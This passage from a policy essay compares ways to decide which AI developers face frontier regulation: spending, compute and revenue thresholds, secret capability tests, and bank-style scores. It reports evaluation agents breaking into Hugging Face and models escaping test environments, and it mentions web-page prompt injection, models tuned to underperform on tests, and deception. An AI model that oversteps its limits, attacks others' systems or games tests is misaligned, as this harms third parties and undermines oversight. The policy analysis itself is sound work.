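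Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A rule that requires a report for each new model invites arguments over that definition, because developers constantly adjust and combine their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that each company report at regular intervals on new abilities and dangerous behaviour in all its models, with extra reports before major decisions.

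### Objections to a spending threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to the objection that a developer could split its research among several companies, each below $1 billion. They argue that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one, including in banking, and that so few developers work at the frontier that a sham division would be obvious. Their argument is convincing, and bank thresholds have long counted the assets of a whole group.

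They find it much harder to deal with dangerous abilities that spread to smaller developers. If a company with a modest budget can train a model that helps make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold doesn't cover that company. They concede that regulating large developers might not be enough in that case, and that they have no very good answer beyond making infrastructure and other defences much stronger.

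Bommasani and colleagues raise the same problem when they advise against generic thresholds based on the developer. They give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small firm with hugely influential models. They also worry that ordinary measures of company size would cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI research spending would address the concern about large firms, but it could still miss small ones like DeepSeek.

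The threshold would also need more updating than Ball and Ramakrishnan expect. They argue, plausibly, that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, but these companies' spending can change very quickly. Suppose the largest developer spends $10 billion a year on research and every developer doubles its spending annually. In two years, a $1 billion threshold would fall from a tenth of the largest developer's spending to a fortieth, and many companies well behind the frontier would have crossed it. A fixed dollar amount would go out of date as the $50 billion bank threshold did, but faster.

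Defining the spending could also be difficult. The sample definition covers work on models meant to show adaptability or reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A developer whose spending is near $1 billion could argue that some of its projects are less ambitious than that. A spending threshold would replace some disputes about which operations count as training with disputes about which salaries and experiments count as frontier research.

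### Anthropic's combination and how the triggers differ

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed a combination of compute, revenue and spending. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, from July 2025, mentioned revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion, as possible cutoffs. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggested that a law should cover developers that meet two conditions:

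- They develop models that need more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also expects that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

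The spending alternative would close the largest gap in the state laws by covering well-funded developers that have nothing to sell. The lower compute threshold would also cover many models that the state laws do not. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules because they would apply to its competitors as well as itself, but that is no reason to think the combination is badly designed.

The four developers below are invented.

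| Developer | Full duties under state law | Anthropic's proposal | $1 billion research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $3 billion of AI research | No | Covered | Covered |
| B: model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion of AI revenue, $1.5 billion of AI research | No | Covered | Covered |
| C: model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $30 billion of retail revenue, $400 million of AI research | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
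| D: model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP that is very good at hacking, $100 million of AI revenue, $200 million of AI research | No | Not covered | Not covered |

State law treats the retailer more strictly than the well-funded laboratory, when it should probably do the reverse. None of the three triggers applies to developer D, whose model might be the most dangerous. The rules would cover D only if they included a test of what the model can do or gave an official the power to designate it.

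### Test results as a trigger

The federal government adopted a capability threshold in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide how well a model must perform on it to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies.

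The order's formal consequences are mild. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

This threshold measures the feared ability itself and would apply to developer D's model regardless of compute, if D volunteered the model for testing. However, it is hard for outsiders to verify. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which models they covered. An AI developer therefore has to ask the government whether its model is covered, whereas a bank can compare its own balance sheet with the $250 billion threshold.

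Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the secrecy. The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them. Hiding the rule itself is harder to justify, especially when the government has intervened in releases without a rule. Thomas writes that the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* also criticises the "unspecified criteria".

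Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that any trigger based on dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for them, because finding one would bring the developer under strict rules. This could make everyone less safe, since the public relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that abilities appear during training, when they are hardest to assess, and that experts still disagree about how to measure some of the most worrying ones, such as a tendency to deceive.

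Lawmakers could largely remove the incentive to avoid testing by requiring developers above a set level of compute or spending to test their models. Developers could then no longer escape the law by not testing, because not testing would itself break the law. Independent testers would also help, since a developer could still run a weak test or make its model perform badly on one.

Several proposals would move gradually towards capability tests. Thomas proposes a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The threshold would start at 10^26 FLOP, and the government supervisor would later replace it with a capability test. Thomas would not let the industry body set the threshold, because established developers would want to draw the boundary to their own advantage. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to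 have a federal AI standards centre define frontier models by relevant capabilities.

### Proposals based on systemically important banks

A few proposals borrow directly from the rules for systemically important financial firms. They do not all have the same harm in mind.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the G-SIB framework and suggests that an AI company's obligations could grow with its systemic importance. The aim is to stop a few companies from becoming too big to fail or gaining too much influence over society. The idea resembles the G-SIB surcharge more than a single threshold, because obligations would increase in steps.

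*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that if many banks run their AI agents on the same model, one successful attack on it could affect them all, and that the model becomes a more valuable target as more banks adopt it. European and British rules already provide for special supervision of technology suppliers that are critical to finance, based on how important they are, how easily customers could replace them, and how many firms rely on them. The paper argues that a shared AI model meets these criteria, although no regime yet supervises a model provider on this basis. It also proposes a charge that rises with concentration, like the extra capital required of G-SIBs.

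New Consensus, a policy organisation, worries about the effects of a major AI or computing provider going bankrupt. It proposes calling such providers "Systemically Important Technology Institutions" and turning any that fail into public research utilities. Basis Point Insight's *The Rise of Tech Companies and Global Financial Stability Risks* traces a nearly identical term to two academics who applied it to large technology companies in 2020.

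Financial failure is also the subject of a January 2026 letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as chair of FSOC, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). It warned that technology companies were borrowing huge sums through complex and opaque debt markets to build data centres. The bank criteria apply almost unchanged to this danger, because it depends on who lent the money and how much they could lose. Training compute is nearly irrelevant, since a company could owe $100 billion for data centres without having trained a dangerous model.

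None of these proposals appears to set out a complete score with indicators and weights. Thomas doubts that a committee like FSOC would be the right body to supervise AI, because such committees have proved cumbersome. FSOC's record with insurers gives that view some support.

### An invented score for two developers

The following example uses invented developers and figures to show how AI developers could be scored with a simplified version of the G-SIB method, which averages each bank's share of several totals. Developer X trains very large models but has few customers, while Developer Y trains smaller models that many people and businesses use.

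| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all developers' training compute | 40 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Share of users | 10 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Share of businesses that depend on an AI provider | 10 per cent | 40 per cent |
| **Score with equal weights** | **20** | **33.3** |
| **Score with weights of 80, 10 and 10 per cent** | **34** | **20.5** |

With equal weights, X scores (40 + 10 + 10) ÷ 3 = 20. If compute counts for 80 per cent, X scores 0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 34. If the other two indicators split the remaining weight equally, X replaces Y in first place once compute counts for more than about 57 per cent.

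The right weight depends on which harm the regulator wants to prevent, and data about X and Y can't determine that. If the regulator fears that a fault or an attack could stop thousands of businesses from working, Y is clearly the greater concern. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of hidden instructions on a web page that trick an AI agent into revealing private information. Such an attack could do enormous damage through a widely used model that has no exceptional abilities. If the regulator fears a new ability that nobody knows how to control, X is probably the greater concern, even though it has few customers.

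A regulator worried about both harms could keep two separate scores. If it averaged them, X could offset its very large models by having few users. Bank regulators rejected a weighted average for the tailoring rule because of the same problem.

Even this simple score would require data that no AI regulator routinely collects from every large developer:

- the training compute of each model, measured in the same way for every developer, including those abroad
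- the number of active users, including people who reach a model through another company's product
- the businesses that depend on each provider, and how quickly they could switch to another
- downloads of models with published parameters, and which cloud companies run them
- results of comparable capability tests, including for models that developers use only internally

Switching time matters because a business that can change providers within an hour does not depend heavily on any one of them. The G-SIB score has a category for how easily a bank's services can be replaced. Bommasani and colleagues note that, for downloadable models, the regulator would need other ways to monitor the market.

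AI developers above a fairly low compute threshold could report these data on a detailed form, as large American banks do. The regulator would have to check the first figures carefully before basing duties on a score, or it could repeat the Federal Reserve's mistake over the weight for unstable funding.

### What the Hugging Face intrusion means for user numbers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to an investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments as evidence that some AI risks are very real.

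A count of users would not have helped anyone foresee this attack, because the agents were taking a test rather than serving customers, and the victim did not have to use OpenAI's products to be harmed. An unreleased model has no outside users, so a threshold based on the model's users would not cover it, however dangerous it is.

Counting users across the whole company works better in this case, but only because OpenAI happens to have so many customers for its other products that almost any such threshold would cover it. A laboratory with equally capable agents and no public product would not be covered. A revenue threshold has the same weakness. In the invented example, X's equal-weighted score would fall from 20 to 13.3 if it had no users or dependent businesses, although its agents could still attack somebody else's computers.

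A test just before release would also come too late to prevent an attack during testing. Compute and research spending are better criteria in this respect, because a developer can estimate both before it starts an evaluation. But neither measures how many agents the developer is running or whether they can reach the internet, which had much more to do with the danger in July. A rule for internal use would have to cover those factors directly.

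The definition of a reportable incident also matters. Anthropic's proposal would require risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the released ones, which is an improvement on counting users. But its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not meet that condition, and would then have to qualify under another part of the definition, such as harm from a catastrophic risk. If it did not, a developer above every threshold in the law would have no duty to report the kind of event that regulators most need to know about.
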